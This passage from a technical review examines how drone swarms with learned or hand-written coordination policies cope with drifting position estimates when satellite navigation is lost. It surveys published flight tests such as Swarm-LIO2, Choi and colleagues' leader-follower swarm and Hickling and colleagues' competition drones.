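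Map matches limit the drift but cause sudden jumps. If a match corrects one drone by 20 metres between two messages sent a tenth of a second apart, its neighbours' software could calculate that it moved at 200 metres per second. The drone's position relative to any neighbour that hasn't had a match also stays wrong by 20 metres. Even if every drone gets a match that is accurate to 5 metres, the typical error in the relative position of two drones is 7 metres, which is too much when they are spaced 10 metres apart.

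The drones' coordinate axes may also point in different directions, because odometry measures movement from each drone's starting position and the heading its software assumed there. If two drones' axes differ by 5 degrees, a neighbour flying parallel at 20 metres per second appears to move sideways at 1.7 metres per second.

No published experiment appears to have tested a coordination policy trained on satellite positions with estimates that drift and jump, so its response can only be inferred. Under the formation rule used earlier for one spoofed drone, each drone would end up out of place by the difference between its own error and the group's average error. A learned policy might fail to avoid a neighbour 5 metres away because the reported distance is 33 metres.

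### Rebuilding a shared frame

Designers can keep the original policy if other software works out how the drones' coordinates differ. Suppose drone A estimates that it is at 118 metres east, and its camera measures drone B 10 metres further east. This puts B at 128 metres in A's coordinates. If B reports 100 metres, A's software adds 28 metres to B's later reports. At 20 metres per second and with 1% drift, the error in this correction typically grows by only about 0.3 metres per second, so the correction remains usable if the drones lose sight of each other for several seconds.

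*EGO-Swarm* (2020) describes an early version of this method. Each drone broadcasts its planned path, and its neighbours compare its expected position with the one they measure by depth camera. This works only if the drones follow their planned paths closely and at least one of any two drones that might collide can see the other. The system plans each path by optimising a hand-written score, so its coordination is not learned.

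Radio ranging can also provide relative positions, although a single distance gives no direction. Suppose B is hovering 10 metres from A, and A flies 3 metres east. If the distance falls to 7 metres, B was to the east, and if it rises to 13, B was to the west. If it becomes 10.4 metres, B was directly north or south, and A has to fly north or south to find out which. Two drones that fly in parallel at the same speed can't determine direction this way, because the distance between them doesn't change.

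In *An Autonomous Swarm of Micro Flying Robots with Range-based Relative Localization* (2020), Li, Coppola and colleagues used a Kalman filter to combine such distances with each drone's measured velocity, turning rate and height. Five tiny quadcopters flew in formation and through a window. *Omni-swarm* (2021) combined radio ranging with cameras and motion sensors, and its drones also flew in formation, using an optimised planner.

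Ego-v2, built by Zhou and colleagues (2022), was an influential demonstration of flight through dense forest, and it also used an optimised planner. *Back to Newton's Laws* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) says that Ego-v2 relied on radio ranging and drone detection in its real flights because its planner needs accurate relative positions.

*Preserving Relative Localization of FoV-Limited Drone Swarm via Active Mutual Observation* (2024) deals with gaps in what the drones can see. One drone acts as leader and tracks how uncertain each relative position is. It selects a pair of drones and turns one to bring the other into view. A Kalman filter then updates the estimated drift, and the leader sends the result to the group.

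Learning can help even if the coordination policy stays the same. *Mr. Virgil* (2025) describes a network that identifies each detected drone by comparing the whole set of camera detections with the whole set of expected positions. When the researchers added heavy noise to the odometry, the estimates fluctuated while the drones were hidden from each other but settled quickly once the drones were visible again.

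### Five drones in a forest

*Swarm-LIO2* (2024) gives one of the most detailed accounts of a shared coordinate frame in real flight. Each drone carries a laser scanner and reflective tape. It estimates its own movement from successive scans and locates its neighbours by the bright reflections from their tape. The drones exchange these measurements by radio and calculate the shift and rotation between their coordinate frames. To start this calculation, one drone flies a figure of eight in view of the others. The software also estimates the offsets between the drones' clocks, so the group doesn't need satellite time.

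Five drones flew through dense forest to targets 40 metres away without colliding, although trees often hid them from each other. They used a planner adapted from *EGO-Swarm* and the system by Zhou and colleagues. The drones' separate estimates of each path agreed to within about 5 centimetres. The researchers had no independent record of the true paths, so the estimates could have matched and still been slightly wrong. In a simulated forest, where the true positions were known, the average error was about 8 centimetres.

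The flights were too short to test long-term drift, since a 1% drift over 40 metres is only 40 centimetres. The paper leaves that test to future work.

This method also depends on the radio link. The drones lost about 11% of messages in the real flights, apparently without serious effects. In simulation, the average error hardly changed even when every message was lost, but that average excluded periods when drones had lost contact. After two seconds without contact, the software stops estimating the missing neighbour's position, so jamming the radio link could remove the shared frame even if the laser scanners still worked.

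A learned policy has flown outdoors using a frame from the previous version of this system. *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that makes several drones surround a moving one. In simulation at 2 metres per second, teams of two to four pursuers succeeded every time in open space and in 91 to 95% of runs with three obstacles. Without further training of the policy, the real drones surrounded their target among fixed obstacles and did not collide. However, the pursuers took the target's position from the shared estimates instead of detecting it themselves, which made the task easier.

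A shared frame also lets one drone's map match correct the whole group's coordinates. If the match shows that the drone's estimate is 20 metres too far east, the software can shift every drone's coordinates 20 metres west. The relative positions stay the same, so no neighbour appears to jump. But a wrong match would misplace the whole group.

### A shared frame from a floor plan

Drones can also get a shared coordinate frame by locating themselves on the same map. Hickling, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Autonomous Decision-Making for Cooperative Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles*, combined this approach with learned guidance and learned task allocation. Their two drones won a NATO-funded competition in London in August 2024, where four teams flew search-and-rescue missions through a mock building.

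A ground computer stored the floor plan and used a trained network to divide the tasks among the drones. Each drone found its position by laser mapping, which builds a map from successive scans while locating the drone on it. A second network on each drone received a depth image, a laser scan, and the distance and direction to the next waypoint. It set the drone's forward speed, vertical speed and turning rate.

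Laser mapping was accurate horizontally, but the height estimate drifted badly in the corridors because the plain walls had few features for the software to match. Hickling and colleagues corrected the height estimate using a depth camera that measured the distance to the floor and vertical speed from the motion sensors. The two drones mapped the building in 134 seconds, while one drone took 287 seconds.

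The guidance network was trained in simulation and did not properly account for the real drones' momentum, so it sometimes steered them too close to obstacles. The team added a hand-written rule that pushed a drone away from anything within 0.6 metres. On the competition layout, the learned task allocation produced the same total distance as three conventional methods. On a simpler layout, its total distance was 21.2 metres, compared with 26.3 metres for the best conventional method.

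The competition was not a difficult test of coordination under drift. The building's floor plan measured only 10.8 by 6 metres, and the drones rarely had to react to each other at close range because the ground computer kept their routes from crossing. In the delivery task, the second drone also waited on the ground until the first had completed its first delivery.

### Retraining on drift and jumps

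A developer could instead retrain the policy with realistic errors. In the simulator, each drone's position error would grow as it flew and shrink suddenly at a map match:

new error = old error + drift rate × distance flown + random noise

At a drift rate of 1% and a speed of 20 metres per second, the position error grows by 0.2 metres per second. Each drone would need its own drift rate and direction, because an error shared by the whole group would leave their relative positions correct, and the policy would not learn to handle errors in them. The reward would depend on the true positions, as in Zongo and colleagues' training.

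The policy might learn not to swerve when a neighbour appears to jump 20 metres. It could also learn to keep a greater distance from its neighbours as the flight goes on, especially if it receives the estimator's uncertainty.

Retraining cannot recover the missing information, though. In the 2-kilometre example, the reported distance between two drones may be wrong by up to 40 metres. To be sure of staying 10 metres apart, they would have to keep a reported distance of 50 metres. The same number of drones would then take up 25 times the area they would at a 10-metre spacing. Retraining on coordinates alone therefore suits widely spaced groups much better than tight formations.

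The closest published work involves a single drone. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy with memory that uses a stereo camera and visual-inertial odometry. The policy first learned from routes calculated by a conventional planner, then trained in increasingly difficult simulations with randomised conditions. Without retraining, it flew outdoors among obstacles and on a type of drone it had not been trained on. This suggests that training with varied errors can carry over to real odometry, but a single-drone test cannot show how a policy handles errors in the positions of neighbouring drones.

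Zhang and colleagues found that leaving out a drifting input can work better than using it. They flew a single drone past obstacles ten times each at target speeds of 4, 7 and 10 metres per second. A policy that received its velocity from visual-inertial odometry succeeded less often than one that received it from motion capture, which tracks the drone with cameras around the room, and the gap was wider at higher speeds. A policy trained without velocity input did as well as the one with motion capture. It had memory, so it could work out its own movement from earlier depth images and commands. The drone only had to reach the area behind the obstacles, which is much easier without coordinates than finding a distant address.

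### Policies that use relative positions

Drones can also coordinate using what they measure around them. Drift in their position estimates then has no direct effect on how they avoid each other, because the policy never subtracts one reported position from another.

In *Vision-based Drone Flocking in Outdoor Environments*, Schilling, Schiano and Floreano (2020) gave each drone four cameras and a trained network that detected other drones. Software calculated a neighbour's distance from its apparent size and tracked its movement between images. Hand-written rules kept the flock together. Three drones flew outdoors for a total of 30 minutes without a collision, at no more than 0.5 metres per second. In the three flights that the paper describes in detail, no two drones came closer than 1.37 metres.

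Schilling and colleagues used the drones' precise satellite receivers only to measure the results. But each drone took its own velocity from the autopilot's state estimate, and the paper does not specify which sensors that estimate used. The flights are good evidence that drones can avoid each other using cameras, but weaker evidence that the whole system would work under jamming.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network to handle the coordination itself, using a simulator that calculated how a small change in a command would affect the rest of the flight. They adjusted the network directly from that result. The other drones appeared in training as moving obstacles. In a real test, two groups of three drones flew through a narrow gate from opposite sides, using depth cameras and no communication. All six reached their goals. Some waited, followed another drone or backed away, although training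 did not reward cooperation. However, motion capture supplied each drone's velocity and the direction to its goal, so the drones did not navigate entirely on their own.

*Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) removed that outside help. Its group had one leader, which followed stored waypoints with a hand-written planner, and four followers with a learned policy. The followers did not know the destination or which drone was the leader. Each used a laser scanner to measure obstacles and the relative positions and velocities of up to six neighbours. Training rewarded them for staying close to the group without hitting anything, so when the leader moved, the others followed.

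The researchers withheld each follower's own position from the policy, although laser odometry provided an estimate of it, because they were concerned that the network would learn to associate particular coordinates with particular actions, which would fail in a new place. They also trained the policy with hidden neighbours, processing delays of up to 0.2 seconds and typical errors of 2 centimetres in relative position. These conditions resemble what the laser scanner would produce in flight, but a 28-metre error between odometry estimates is 1,400 times larger than the simulated position error.

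In a realistic simulated forest, the learned policy brought the whole group to its destination in 72% of runs, compared with 5 to 31% for three hand-written methods. Choi and colleagues gave all four methods the same simulated sensors, but they tuned the hand-written ones themselves. With ten followers instead of the four used in training, the learned policy's success rate among pillars 5 metres apart fell from 97% to 46%. The larger group was about 4.6 metres wide, which left little room to pass.

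Hand-written rules can also hold a group together without coordinates. In *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (Horyna, Jung and colleagues, 2025), each drone measures its neighbours' relative positions and aims for the centre of a circle through them. Height and heading come from other sensors. In simulation and real flights, the group stayed together even when every drone lost its horizontal position estimate. The whole formation drifts slowly, but a single drone in the same situation would have no reference for steadying itself.

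### What a group gives up without coordinates

Relative measurements keep the drones apart but don't show where the group is. In Choi and colleagues' system, only the leader's position estimate guides the group to its destination. If that estimate is 20 metres wrong after 2 kilometres, all five drones arrive about 20 metres from the target, with their spacing intact. Spoofing a leader that used satellite positions could likewise take the whole group off course.

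Staying inside a boundary is difficult for the same reason. A follower without coordinates can't detect a geofence, and it may cross one while avoiding an obstacle even if the leader stays inside. The designer could add a geofence check that uses the follower's odometry, but after 2 kilometres that check would also be about 20 metres wrong, so the margin inside the fence would have to grow with the distance flown.

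Relative sensing also limits how far apart the drones can fly. Choi and colleagues' laser scanners could not reliably detect a small drone beyond about 10 metres, so the formation in the earlier example would be at the limit of their range. If a follower lost sight of every neighbour, the reward trained it to descend in search of them. With a shared coordinate frame, it could have flown to an agreed meeting point instead.

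A design could use relative measurements to avoid collisions and estimated coordinates only to choose the general direction. Drift would then make the group miss its destination without making its members collide. Occasional map matches could correct the direction, provided the software applied the correction gradually or to the whole group at once.

### How far have the flight tests gone?

The table lists the tests with enough published detail to compare. "Optimised" means that the drones chose their paths by minimising a hand-written score.

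| Test | Drones and setting | Coordination | Positioning | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schilling and colleagues | 3, outdoors | Hand-written rules, learned detector | Camera for neighbours, autopilot for own velocity | None in 30 minutes |
| *Swarm-LIO2* | 5, dense forest | Optimised | Estimates agreed to about 5 cm | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | 6, indoors | Learned | Motion capture for velocity and goal direction | None in the run described |
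| Hickling and colleagues | 2, indoors | Learned, with a hand-written safety rule | Laser mapping, with corrected height | None reported |
| Choi and colleagues | 5, at two indoor and three outdoor sites | Learned followers, hand-written leader | No error figure, closest pair 1.3 to 1.6 m apart on average | None, but only one flight per site |

None of these reports describes active jamming or spoofing. Flying indoors or ignoring the satellite receiver removes the satellite position, but jamming may also disrupt the radio links that a group uses to share measurements. Choi and colleagues' followers should cope best with radio interference, because they exchange no messages and their laser scanners don't depend on radio. Groups that rebuild a shared coordinate frame or receive tasks from a ground computer are more exposed to it.

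The tests also leave out a group's switch away from satellite navigation in mid-flight. By then, spoofing may already have given the drones false positions and velocities, and each drone may switch at a different time. Direct measurements between neighbours should help, since they don't depend on the drones' estimates of their starting positions. But a flight test would have to include the switch to show whether a learned policy can handle it.
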